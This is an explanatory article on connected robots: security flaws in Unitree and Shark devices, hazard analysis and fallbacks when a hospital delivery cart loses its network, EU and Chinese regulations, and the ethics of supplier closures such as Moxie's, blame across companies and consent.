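| Unitree G1 EDU: flaws in the robot's software | A new version for each robot | 1 September 2026, five days after publication |

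Modern Robotics gives the September date and notes that Laflamme has not tested the new version himself. The cloud repair had already blocked the attack he demonstrated, even though that attack began over Bluetooth.

Owners depend on the supplier to fix flaws in its servers. SharkNinja received tokay0's report on 1 March, and Tom's Hardware described the flaw as still open when tokay0 published the details in July. Owners who heard about it then could do little except disconnect the vacuum.

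Mayoral-Vilches similarly advises Unitree owners to connect the robot only to an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. This keeps most strangers out, but a completely isolated robot cannot receive software fixes. If someone later connects it for a demonstration, as happened with Herb2, it will still have every flaw that the maker has fixed since. One compromise is to connect the robot only to fetch updates, provided that it can otherwise work offline, without a remote operator or a cloud model.

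Makers normally protect each software update with a digital signature, which they create using a secret key. The robot has a matching public key, which can verify a signature but not create one. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a weakness in Unitree's update protection: the robot would trust an update even if an outsider had altered it. The weakness apparently affected every model that Unitree was selling in February 2026, but nobody had published a way to get an altered update onto a robot without its owner's knowledge. Even a well-designed signature system would fail if an intruder stole the maker's secret key, because all of that maker's robots would accept the intruder's software as genuine.

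For most owners, installing updates is still the safer choice. Once a flaw is public, anyone can try to exploit it on a robot that hasn't been updated, whereas to attack through a well-protected update channel, an attacker would first have to break into the maker's systems. But if a supplier closes, its robots will receive no more updates, so an owner who can use one offline has good reason to disconnect it.

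### From possible harm to actual attacks

A successful break-in, like a single stoppage of a robotaxi fleet, shows that harm is possible but not how often it happens. Modern Robotics found no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw, but an owner would probably not notice someone watching through the camera. The supplier's logs might reveal it, if the supplier kept and checked them.

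On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics reports that an attacker could exploit 897 of the 1,134 flaws assessed (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and that only 8 required touching the hardware. Among 255 flaws specific to robots, the group could confirm a repair for 127, though makers may have quietly repaired some of the others. These figures don't measure how often robots are attacked, and they give a flaw in a rare prototype the same weight as one in hundreds of thousands of vacuums.

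Researchers' choice of robots also skews such records. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. A long list of flaws in Unitree robots therefore does not show that they are less secure than robots that nobody has tested.

To check whether other people were searching for ROS robots, DeMarinis and colleagues set up a computer that recorded any attempt to connect to it as if it were one. It recorded only their own search, which they considered far from conclusive because they had used a single computer. Many decoys imitating robots could give a better estimate of how often strangers look for robots, but they would miss anyone who went through a supplier's server, as Azdoufal did.

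## How engineers assess the loss of a connection

There are no reliable figures for how often strangers attack robots or how often an ordinary connection fails during a task, but a maker still has to decide in advance what its robot will do in either case. Engineers approach this decision with hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a machine could cause harm.

### From a fault to a fallback

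In failure mode and effects analysis, a common method, engineers go through a system's parts and services one at a time. For a hospital delivery cart that moves at 1 m/s and gets its jobs from a server over Wi-Fi, the engineer first lists what can fail, such as the radio, the server, the map or the brakes. The entry "server fails" is too vague, because missing, late and wrong answers cause different problems.

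The engineer then traces each fault to its effect on people. Losing the Wi-Fi hurts nobody directly, but it may leave the cart unable to call a lift. The cart then waits in the corridor, the medicine arrives late, and nurses have to steer a bed around the cart. The effect depends on where the cart is and what it carries, so one fault may need several entries.

Engineers then rate the severity and likelihood of each fault. Many companies also rate how hard the fault is to detect, score all three from 1 to 10 and multiply them. The product can be misleading because faults with very different consequences can get the same total. A rare fault that could injure someone might score 9 × 2 × 3 = 54, and a frequent one that delays a meal delivery might score 3 × 6 × 3 = 54. It is safer to deal with the severe faults first, whatever their total.

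To detect a lost link, engineers usually give the robot a watchdog, a timer that runs out if no message arrives. If the server sends ten short messages a second and a cart moving at 1 m/s brakes after missing five in a row, it travels about 50 cm before braking starts and another 25 cm while braking at 2 m/s². Braking after three misses would save 20 cm. But on a link that loses one message in ten at random, the cart would then stop about every two minutes instead of about once every three hours, and staff would soon look for a way to switch off the watchdog.

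The last step is to choose a fallback and repeat the analysis with the fallback included, since it can create hazards of its own.

### Stopping safely or continuing with less

A safe stop ends the task and leaves the robot in a state where it can do little harm. A robot with reduced function keeps working, but more slowly, in a smaller area or without doing the jobs that need the missing service. Reduced function requires more of the robot, which must have working sensors, a usable map and enough onboard computing power. The robotaxis that stopped in traffic in Wuhan would have needed reduced function to pull over.

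On most machines, the simplest safe stop is to cut the power, but a humanoid would fall over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this problem the "fail-passive gap". The four Siemens researchers analysed a Unitree G1 that picks up small cubes in a factory cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. HomeBody and HALO used the same robot model for household tasks.

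A light curtain, a set of light beams across the cell's open side, detects anyone who steps in. A safety controller then sends the G1 robot a stop command by radio, and the robot stands still while keeping its balance. A watchdog triggers the same response if the radio messages cease. The robot is not allowed to move again until a person has reset the system.

Ding and colleagues divide this chain into detection, evaluation and reaction. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for the first two from component data. In a comparable Siemens emergency-stop system, detection and evaluation together fail dangerously about 5.9 times per billion hours, or once in roughly 19,000 years of continuous use. That system reacts with a pair of switches that cut the power, and engineers can calculate their failure rate in the same way. The G1's reaction depends on its balancing software and a computer with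 no safety rating, so nobody can calculate a comparable figure for it. The researchers therefore do not claim that the whole chain meets the highest safety level.

They also interrupted the radio link in four different ways, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. This is encouraging, but with only twelve trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%. In 1.3 seconds, a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.8 metres, which is more than the cell's shorter side. The link was also local. A robot that gets its decisions from a distant server would have to safely end whatever it was doing as well as stay upright.

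Security researchers have taken complete control of G1s, and an intruder who did the same could presumably disable the balanced stop too. The stop's designers cannot fix this weakness from outside the robot.

### Five faults on a hospital delivery robot

The table below is an illustration for a cart that carries medicine in a locked drawer, avoids obstacles with its own sensors, and relies on a server for jobs, lift calls and maps. Its ratings are examples, not measurements.

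| Fault | Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood | How the cart detects it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi lost in a lift | Cart stays inside and blocks the lift | Medium | High, perhaps every trip | Watchdog, plus its own record that it entered a lift | Leave at the chosen floor using on-board sensors, then wait clear of the doors |
| Server down | Carts wait in corridors all over the building; medicine arrives late | Medium to high | Low | Wi-Fi access point answers, server does not | Finish the current delivery, then park in a marked bay; staff carry urgent items |
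| Outdated map | Cart heads for a closed corridor or a new step | Medium, high near stairs | Medium | Sensors disagree with the map | Slow down, keep out of the changed area and request help |
| Faulty update | Every cart brakes late | High | Low | Braking test before the first trip | Stay parked and restore the previous version |
| Forged command | Cart opens its drawer or carries medicine to a stranger | High | Unknown | Sender fails an identity check, or the request breaks a fixed rule | Refuse, keep the drawer locked, stop clear of doors and sound an alarm |

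No single fallback would work for all five faults. Stopping is sensible after a faulty update if the brakes still work, but a robot that stopped in a lift would put the lift out of use. Finishing the job suits a server outage but is risky after a forged command, because an intruder may have assigned the job. Returning to base requires a lift and an accurate map, and asking a person for help requires the connection that the first two faults have removed.

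Choosing the right fallback also requires a correct diagnosis. Replies stop arriving in both of the first two faults, so the cart has to contact the nearest access point to tell them apart. During the other three, the connection may seem perfect, so the watchdog timer never runs out. Identity checks also fail if the intruder controls the server itself, which the flaws in Aethon's hospital robots could have allowed. A rule in the cart's own hardware, such as opening the drawer only for a staff badge, would still protect the medicine.

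### An emergency that also cuts the connection

A table that lists one fault per row can miss combinations of events. *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home* (Matamoros, Seib and Paulus, 2018) reviews the first eleven years of an annual competition in which service robots carry out household tasks in a mock apartment. The three researchers, who have competed and refereed in the league, warn about robots that depend on the cloud. A power failure that disconnected all of them might be only a nuisance on an ordinary day, but during a fire or an earthquake the stranded robots could obstruct the evacuation. The warning is based on reasoning, and the paper does not report an actual case.

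The warning matters for the likelihood rating because fires and earthquakes also cause power failures. Suppose a building has a serious fire once in ten years and its robots are offline 1% of the time. If the two were independent, a fire would coincide with offline robots once in a thousand years. But if half of all fires cut power to the network, the two would coincide about once in twenty years.

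Batteries would keep most robots running, so a disconnected cart could still move out of the way, but it would need a stored map of the exit routes and a way to detect the alarm without the server, such as a microphone. Parking against the nearest wall, which is fine during an ordinary outage, might block a fire door.

Matamoros and colleagues also point out that a delay of a couple of seconds could cause severe harm when a robot is nursing a patient or minding a baby. The league allows cloud services and external computers only if robots remain operational and can fully avoid obstacles. Teams also had a practical reason to prepare for disconnection, because the network at competitions was often unreliable. Every team that used cloud speech recognition also had an offline system.

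### Harm without a broken part

A system can cause harm even when every component works as its designers intended. When San Francisco's traffic lights went dark, Waymo's cars sent requests for confirmation as designed, but staff answered too slowly to keep up with them. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is meant for such cases. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes its four steps. The analyst defines the losses to prevent, diagrams who or what controls each part of the system, identifies control actions that could be unsafe, and works out how each could occur.

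An action can be unsafe because it is missing, because it is wrong in the circumstances, because it comes too early or too late, or because it lasts for the wrong length of time. Consider a remote assistant who gives the hospital cart permission to go through a doorway:

- Without permission, the cart blocks the doorway.
- If the video has frozen, the assistant may give permission while a patient is standing there.
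- If the message takes five seconds, the patient may have stepped in since the assistant looked.
- If permission never expires, the cart may use it a minute later, after waiting for someone else to pass.

All of these can happen while every part is working, except perhaps the video link. The analysis leads to requirements that engineers can test. For example, permission could expire after two seconds, and the cart's own sensors should be able to override it.

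*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to a robot that assists with breast X-rays, for which possible safeguards include timing limits and confirmation steps. Published analyses of cloud-connected delivery or household robots are hard to find, perhaps because makers treat them as confidential. Outsiders therefore usually learn which fallback the makers chose only when a robot uses it.

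### What the rules require

Most of the new legal requirements had not yet taken effect in December 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, a voluntary standard | Personal care robots; the new edition covers service robots more widely | 2014 edition still current in June 2026, with its replacement awaiting approval |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Machinery, including autonomous mobile machines | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
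| EU Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) | Most products with software and a data connection | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Passenger and goods vehicles with level 3 or 4 automation | Issued 30 July 2026; takes effect 1 July 2027 |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation addresses lost connections most directly. It requires that the interruption, return or fluctuation of a network connection not lead to a hazardous situation. In particular, the machine must not start unexpectedly, drop what it is holding, or fail to stop after receiving a stop command. Covering the connection's return is important because a cart that reconnects after ten minutes might otherwise carry out a queue of old commands while someone is leaning on it.

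The old directive requires a wirelessly controlled machine to stop automatically when it loses its signal. The general rule in the regulation that replaces it requires only that the loss cause no hazard, so a cart that loses its signal in a lift could still drive out. Mobile machines under remote control must still stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time. A teleoperated humanoid would therefore have to stop without falling or dropping a pan it is carrying.

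The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to perform their safety functions by themselves, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe place, and only while able to see the work area, directly or by video. But a machine that needs this supervisory function must not be able to operate while the function is inactive. If the hospital's supervisors used the same server as the carts, a strict reading would forbid the carts to finish their deliveries during an outage. The regulation defines supervision as non-permanent, so a short gap may be acceptable, but it sets no time limit.

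The regulation also covers two of the table's less visible faults. Makers must protect safety-related software against accidental or deliberate corruption, and a remotely controlled machine may respond only to its intended control units. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks. The regulation excludes ordinary motor vehicles, so these rules do not apply to robotaxis.

ISO 13482 is the safety standard for service robots. Its second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers physical contact with people and functional safety, meaning the reliability of the control functions that protect people. If the command for a protective stop is sent by radio, the radio link is part of such a function. The standard excludes industrial and medical uses. The 2024 draft also set no requirements for service robots in road traffic or for carrying passengers, so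 other rules would have to cover a pavement robot while it crosses a street.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a security law, treats the maker's own remote data processing as part of the product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The maker must protect commands and programs against unauthorised changes and keep essential functions available after an incident. It must normally provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. These rules do not require every function to work offline. The act excludes medical devices and most road vehicles, which have their own rules.

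Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) reports that China's June 2026 draft standard for autonomous driving was open for comment for one week. According to ifeng, the draft required a car's own system to respond reasonably when communication was unstable or remote assistance failed, without leaving the problem to the remote assistant. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that the final text also covers remote assistance. The ministry's summary, in CCTV News's August 2026 report, mentions rules for when and how a car must reduce risk, but not lost connections specifically.

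Local control alone would not have kept Wuhan's roads clear, because a car operating under local control can still stop in a traffic lane. According to CCTIME's trade report *强制国标落地，高阶自动驾驶驶入规范化发展新阶段* (2026), a level 4 car that develops a fault must move to a safe stopping area. This requirement may do more to keep roads clear, but how much it helps depends on how far the car must go to find such an area and what it should do on an elevated road without a hard shoulder.

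Shanghai requires operators of driverless test and demonstration vehicles to send staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide compiled with the help of language models. The measures, in force since 30 October 2026, also require one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one per three with approval. These limits are reasonable for a single breakdown, but if a shared fault stopped a hundred cars, the operator would need enough crews to set out for all of them within the same 15 minutes.

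### Where the method has trouble

Hazard analysis works best for faults in known components. Makers can test thousands of switches, count how many fail, and calculate the benefit of adding a second one. The method can also account for failures with a shared cause. In the Siemens calculation that Ding and colleagues cite, engineers assume that 10% of dangerous failures affect both of two redundant parts. If each part has a 1% chance of failing in some period, the chance of losing both is then about 0.11%, compared with 0.01% if all failures were independent.

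A 10% allowance for shared failures is much too low when a main server and its backup run under one cloud account, because both stop whenever the account expires. A hospital may also depend on a single supplier without knowing it, since two robot makers can rent computers from the same cloud company. Finding this out requires contracts and supplier lists, which an engineer examining the robot would not normally see.

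Learned models pose a different problem because nobody can list all the ways they fail. A brake may fail to engage or release, but a VLA model can produce almost any movement the arm is capable of, and an update can change which situations lead to a bad one. With weekly updates like Sunday's, a failure rate measured in the first week might not apply by the third. Ding and colleagues mention a learned monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely and intervenes before it is too late, but they note that it provides a level of confidence, not a guarantee that a certifier could accept. For now, it is probably better to enforce simple limits on speed, force and working area outside the model, which engineers can analyse in the usual way. These limits can prevent a violent movement, but they would not stop a cart from delivering the wrong medicine.

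A supplier's closure is the hardest to rate for likelihood, but an engineer can test its effects by blocking the supplier's servers. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that is closing and can no longer meet its duties will have to tell the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, its users. The warning is useful only if the hospital has something to switch to, such as server software it can run itself and copies of its maps. Otherwise the carts will respond as they would to an ordinary server outage, finishing their current deliveries and then staying in their parking bays.

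## How robot ethicists assess dependence on networks

When a hospital's delivery carts depend on a supplier's server, robot ethicists ask whether it is acceptable for the supplier to close without warning, who is responsible if a dose of medicine arrives late, and whether the patients ever agreed to depend on a server they had never heard of. The answers depend partly on facts about robots, such as what the carts will do when the supplier closes, which an engineer can work out. They also depend partly on judgements about what people owe each other.

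### Robots as information technology

In *A Literature Review on New Robotics* (2015), Royakkers and van Est cover robots in the home, care, traffic, policing and war. They say that the new robot is "not usually a self-sufficient system", because it relies on networks such as the internet. Robots therefore raise the familiar information technology problems of privacy, informed consent, hacking and data ownership.

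These problems differ by setting. If a system monitors an older person at home, someone has to decide who may see the records, and whether monitoring is acceptable when dementia keeps the person from knowing about it. A hacker could in theory take over a motorway junction through the messages that cars exchange. In the Iraq war, people used $26 software to intercept video from US drones in 2009. Data collected for one purpose can also be used for another. Amsterdam installed cameras to watch for polluting trucks, and the authorities later used them to find drivers with unpaid fines. A supplier could similarly reuse a floor plan that a vacuum cleaner made for navigation.

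The review grew out of a study that the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch research body, carried out in 2011 and 2012. For each setting, the researchers selected the articles they considered most relevant and asked what robots could do, which ethical questions this raised and which of those needed regulation. They do not state which databases, search terms or inclusion criteria they used, so nobody could repeat the selection. The review is good evidence that ethicists had raised the problems it covers by then, but a problem's absence from it is only weak evidence that they had overlooked it.

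Royakkers and van Est write almost nothing about outages. They call networked cars fragile because hackers could attack them. Their summary sorts the issues under seven headings, such as the robot's lifelike appearance and its degree of autonomy, and none deals with the loss of a connection. They come closest when they discuss lost skills. Drivers who rely on automated assistance may no longer drive well enough to take over, and police officers who are used to robots may cope worse with problems that robots cannot solve. By the same reasoning, an outage would do more harm in a hospital where robotic carts have carried the medicine for years and nobody on the staff has time to do it.

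The gap is understandable given the robots of the time. One laundry robot mentioned in the review took 25 minutes to fold a towel, and a lost connection in such a machine would have affected few households.

### Passers-by and unwanted company

Information ethics is the study of how people should behave when they provide or use computers, networks and digital media. *Service Robots in Public Spaces*, an article by Oliver Bendel in Telepolis, applies it to robots on pavements and in shopping centres but leaves out homes and hospitals. Informational autonomy, a central concept, means being able to get information for oneself, see one's own personal data and correct them if necessary.

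Someone who walks past a security robot has little informational autonomy, because they don't know what it recorded and have no account where they could find out. A delivery robot's camera is also low enough to film up people's skirts. Bendel suggests training delivery robots not to record certain parts of the body, and encrypting a security robot's recordings so that only an authorised person can access them. Passers-by cannot check whether the operator has taken either measure, so they have to trust that it has.

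Bendel is more concerned with the data a robot sends out than with the services it needs. Bendel's article describes the K5, a security robot that reports suspicious events to a control centre, where staff decide what to do. It also recommends solar cells or similar equipment, on the grounds that a robot with its own power supply "practically never fails". But a solar-powered K5 that lost its connection would keep patrolling without being able to report a burglary. Bendel's conference abstract *Service Robots from an Ethical Point of View* also warns that people can hack, kidnap and abuse service robots.

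Coggins (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots*, criticises the assumption that privacy is only a matter of distributing information properly. One of the thesis's examples is a companion robot whose conversation comes from a program on the manufacturer's server. Most robot ethicists would ask who receives the recordings, but Coggins points out that the robot also greets people and tries to start a conversation whenever they walk past. A house guest who won't leave can intrude on someone's privacy without learning anything new about them, and Coggins argues that a robot can do the same even if it collects no data.

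The difference matters when a designer decides where to run the robot's software. Moving the language model into the robot would keep the recordings at home but would not stop the small talk. With a connection, the supplier could also send an update that makes the robot more talkative.

A sceptic might say that Coggins describes a loss of solitude, not privacy. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters in practice because a law that protects only personal data would not cover the intrusion. A stronger objection is that owners can switch the robot off. Coggins answers with the psychologist Sherry Turkle's argument that people may put the imagined needs of a baby-like robot before their own. Graduate students working late at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology near Kismet, a robot with an expressive face, hung a curtain in front of it because its gaze distracted them. The anecdote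 makes the harm plausible, but it doesn't show how many owners would find it hard to switch a robot off.

### Who is to blame when several companies contribute

The simplest case for a maker to answer for is a robot that does all its own computing. A connected robot may depend on a supplier, a cloud company, a network operator and a remote helper. Fosch Villaronga and Millard, in *Cloud Robotics Law and Regulation*, observe that work on robot law and ethics concentrates on the robot and largely ignores the processing behind it. One argument about that processing runs as follows:

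1. A person or company is to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen and prevented it.
2. The supplier, cloud company, network operator and remote helper each see and control only part of the system.
3. Some failures arise only when several parts combine.
4. Therefore a connected robot can harm someone although nobody is to blame.

Suppose a home robot can safely handle a delay of up to 500 ms. The cloud company promises to answer within 300 ms, and the network operator promises to carry the messages within another 300 ms. One evening each takes 290 ms, so both companies keep their promises, but the total delay is 580 ms. A remote helper sees nothing wrong in a slightly old picture and approves a movement, and the robot pours hot tea over someone's hand.

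The supplier is still to blame in this case, because it chose two services whose limits add up to 600 ms for a robot that can handle only 500 ms. Whoever puts the parts together can often foresee how they will combine, so the second premise does not excuse them. The argument is stronger if nobody designed the whole system. A hospital might buy its carts, Wi-Fi and lifts from three companies, each of which tested only its own product. Even then, the hospital may be at fault for not testing them together.

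People can also conclude that no one is at fault when they only lack the evidence to tell who is. Eight months after Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, outsiders still could not say who was at fault, because nobody had published the cause. Requiring companies to keep and disclose their logs would help more here than a new theory of responsibility.

A law can require the supplier to compensate anyone its robot injures, whichever company caused the failure, and leave the supplier to recover the money from its partners through contracts. The injured person then has only one company to pursue. Calo (2015) argues that robots will change the law because they combine easily spread data with "the capacity to do physical harm", but that lawyers can build on what they have learned from regulating the internet.

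This reply is convincing about compensation, if the supplier is insured or has enough money to pay. But it does not settle who should have acted differently, which matters to people who work beside the robot. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a participant in a study of caregivers' views imagines a robot taking the wrong drugs to the wrong room and asks, "Who takes the blame?" Another wants "crystal clear accountability and failsafes" because one error could seriously injure a patient.

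The remote assistant is easy to blame because they were the last person to touch the controls. Royakkers and van Est discuss a similar problem with military robots, where an operator who mostly monitors a system may have too little control over its decisions to be reasonably held responsible. A remote assistant whose video has frozen while twenty other robots wait for help is in much the same position.

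Removing the remote human helper would make it easier to assign blame, but it would also remove a human check, which is one of the benefits of a connection. Letting helpers refuse requests without penalty would be fairer. If the company gives helpers only ten seconds per decision, it should accept most of the blame for hasty decisions.

### What a supplier owes people who rely on its robot

When Embodied closed and its companion robot Moxie could no longer talk, it was clear who had made the decision. The ethical question was what the company owed the children. An argument for a duty to them, and to other people in similar positions, has three premises:

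1. Anyone who invites vulnerable people to rely on them, knowing that a sudden end would hurt those people, owes them either continuity or a fair ending.
2. Some suppliers invite children, patients or older people to rely on their robots.
3. A sudden end to the service would hurt many of these users.
4. Therefore these suppliers owe them continuity or a fair ending.

The second premise is easy to support for companion robots. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Moxie closure, quotes advertising that describes such robots as "always patient, always present". People can also rely on a robot for practical reasons, whether or not they are fond of it. *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018), an advisory opinion by Austria's Bioethics Commission, notes that older people who receive care at home depend heavily on networks of services, which would now include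 technical maintenance. If a robot enables someone to stay in their flat, the closure of its supplier could force them to move.

There is good evidence that people become attached to robots. Yang and colleagues cite a four-year study of 19 families with robots that helped children read. Eighteen kept the robot after the children had outgrown it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) mentions mourning ceremonies in Japan for Sony's Aibo robot dogs after repair services ended. Videos of the Moxie closure show children crying. This evidence does not establish how long the distress lasts, but the third premise requires only that it is real and serious.

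The first premise fits how people judge similar cases. A childminder, for example, may resign but may not walk out halfway through the afternoon. Under the argument, a supplier may likewise close if it does so fairly.

Yang and colleagues showed 72 US adults a four-minute compilation of children reacting to the closure. The participants then wrote about who was responsible for the children's suffering and whether such a service should have to continue after the company closes. They named the company most often, but many also mentioned parents, developers, marketers or the government. They were almost evenly split on whether the service should have to continue, and a substantial share were unsure.

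The most common objection was that a bankrupt company cannot pay for servers. This is a good reason to impose the duty earlier, when the supplier sells the robot and can still prepare. If servers cost $2 per robot per month, for example, setting aside $24 at the sale would pay for a year, which is about 3% of what Moxie cost. The real figure would be higher because the software would also need maintenance. Yang and colleagues suggest insurance, money held in escrow or a documented transition plan, instead of a duty to provide the service forever. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* also raises the possibility of a contract requiring the company to publish its code.

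Other participants thought the attachment itself was unhealthy. If they are right, companies should not sell robots as friends, and the case for keeping such a robot running indefinitely is weak. Children who are already attached would still probably cope better with a gradual end than an abrupt one. A third group saw the closure as a lesson in loss, comparable to the death of a pet, but parents could teach that lesson just as well with a month's notice.

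Many of the participants' proposals were technical. One participant wrote that the company should have made Moxie "not reliant on the internet or the company's servers for basic functions". Yang and colleagues recommend that a robot provide full service when it is online, reduced service when it has only the home network, and basic companionship when it has no connection.

A legal requirement of this kind could make robots more expensive. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) describes how socially assistive robots often leave coordination, heavy computation and storage to remote systems, which can help keep hardware affordable. If every robot needed a computer that could hold a free conversation by itself, some families who would benefit from a robot might not be able to afford one. But the added cost depends on which functions count as basic. Requiring only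 recorded stories and games would add little to the price because they need very little computing power.

Yang and colleagues write that their survey finding "mandates" offline functions, but the opinions of 72 people can't establish that suppliers have this duty without an argument like the one above. The participants were also not the affected families. They had just watched children cry, which should have increased support for continuity and makes the even split more striking. Democrats tended to blame the company and favour legislation, whereas Republicans put more emphasis on parents and on market solutions, such as a monthly fee of $10. With so few participants, these differences are only suggestive.

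Ending a robot's service fairly involves more than giving notice. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) also includes deleting or archiving the user's data and the models learned from them, and supporting people who have become attached, among the steps involved. These aims can conflict, because deleting a robot's memories of a child protects the child's privacy but also removes much of what made the robot seem like a friend. The supplier could let the family save a copy before deleting its own.

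Keeping the servers running may not be enough to preserve continuity. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, an update that changes a companion's identity or behaviour can feel like losing it. A supplier that replaces Moxie's language model with a cheaper one might therefore hurt some children, even if the robot still works.

### Consent to a hidden dependence

A supplier might reply that its customers accepted the risk when they bought the robot. The argument against this reply is short:

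1. People accept a risk only if they could reasonably have known about it.
2. Many users cannot tell which of a robot's functions need a server, who runs the server or how long it will stay open.
3. Therefore these users have not accepted the risk of losing those functions.

The second premise is true of many robots now, but suppliers could change that. They could print on the box what works without the internet and the earliest date on which the servers may close. Yang and colleagues recommend explaining the dependence in plain language when the robot is sold. A clause deep in the terms of use would not inform buyers as well. Coggins notes that such agreements often let the maker use a robot's recordings as it wishes, and few people would say an owner had made an informed choice about this just by pressing "accept".

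Even clear information may not be enough for informed consent. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) examines informed consent alongside ethical work on how social robots influence and deceive people. A buyer who understood on the first day that a robot could lose its servers might still come to depend on it as a companion, far more than they intended when they agreed to own a gadget.

Consent also has to come from the right person. A young child cannot give it, and a person with advanced dementia may not be able to either, so a parent or guardian has to decide. The owner of a home humanoid may agree to let a remote operator see the kitchen, but cannot agree on behalf of a guest who doesn't know that anyone is watching. Nobody asked the drivers stuck behind stopped robotaxis in Wuhan whether they accepted the risk. Consent cannot justify the risk to such people, so safety rules and a fair balance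 of benefits and harms have to justify it.

The best reply to the argument is that people already accept this kind of dependence when they use phones and electricity. Almost nobody can explain how a power grid works, yet it would be odd to say that people use electricity without their consent. The first premise is therefore too strong, because people can reasonably rely on something they do not understand if trustworthy rules protect them.

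But robot owners lack protections that many electricity customers have. In many countries regulators set standards for power companies, and if one goes bankrupt another can take over its customers. When Embodied closed, no other company had to take over its service. Phones are a closer comparison, since they also lose apps and updates. But a phone that loses one app can still make calls, while a companion robot that can no longer hold a conversation has lost its main purpose.

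Consent to a connection means less when people have no good alternative. An owner who refuses one may also miss fixes for known security flaws, or remote help from a person who could free a stuck robot. For some users, the connection is the main benefit. Royakkers and van Est describe Kompai, a wheeled home robot that lets a resident talk to a doctor by video.

A robot can also reduce a person's dependence on other people. The Bioethics Commission sees this as a possible advantage for older people, provided they control the technology themselves. Someone who often waits two hours for a carer to bring a drink might reasonably prefer a robot that is offline for one hour a week. They need to know about the outage to make that choice, and they may still want to be able to phone the carer.

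### Outages in recent ethics research

Some writers have specifically examined robots' network connections. Borenstein and Miller (2013), in *Robots and the Internet*, discussed the concerns that a robot's internet connection raises. Fosch-Villaronga and Millard, in *Loud and Cloud*, addressed human responsibility for cloud robotics. But ethicists have paid more attention to some kinds of connection failure than to others.

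Work from 2025 and 2026 deals mostly with permanent loss of service. Yang and colleagues write mainly about the closure of a service, while *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* treats it as one of several harms and *Responsible Personalisation* as the last stage of a robot's life. Temporary outages receive much less attention. *AI-IoT-Robotics Integration* (2026), a survey of connected robots, mentions unreliable networks in its discussion of security and calls for clear guidelines on responsibility and fallback behaviour. *DART* lists network reliability as a challenge alongside privacy, security and device synchronisation.

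Kegel's 2025 thesis, *Moral Machines*, includes a scoping review of ethics in encounters between customers and service robots. Scoping reviews map existing research without necessarily judging the strength of the evidence. Kegel sorts existing knowledge into a five-pillar framework and calls the field understudied. In the abstract, Kegel highlights customers' trust, the moral behaviour of robots and the trade-off between morality and efficiency, but does not mention networks.

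Temporary outages, unlike closures, raise ethical questions about fair distribution. If a hospital's backup server can support only half the carts, someone has to decide which wards go without. If too many home robots need remote help at once, a supplier might serve customers with expensive subscriptions first, even when a robot on a cheaper plan is blocking a wheelchair user's door. Ethicists could adapt work on similar problems in medicine and emergency planning to robots.

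A literature review can show that researchers have discussed a problem. If it publishes its search method, it can also show that few of the papers it found discussed the problem, though it may have missed relevant work that uses other terms, such as "resilience" or "dependability". It cannot show that a problem is rare in practice, because researchers may not have looked for it.

Philosophical argument can show what follows from a set of premises and which premise a disagreement depends on. In the hot tea example, it revealed a mistake by the supplier that was hard to see because of the number of companies involved. It cannot establish the facts that the premises rely on, such as whether children suffer lasting harm or how many buyers know what their robot does offline. The Bioethics Commission found in 2018 that most ethical studies of care robots used fictitious examples, because largely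 autonomous care robots were still a project for the future. These studies left open how the same questions would arise in older people's daily lives.

Researchers can now study real cases, and Yang and colleagues propose interviewing families who lost their Moxie robots, once they have had time to come to terms with the loss. In a simpler study, researchers could ask new owners which functions they expect to work without the internet, then disconnect the robot to see which ones do.
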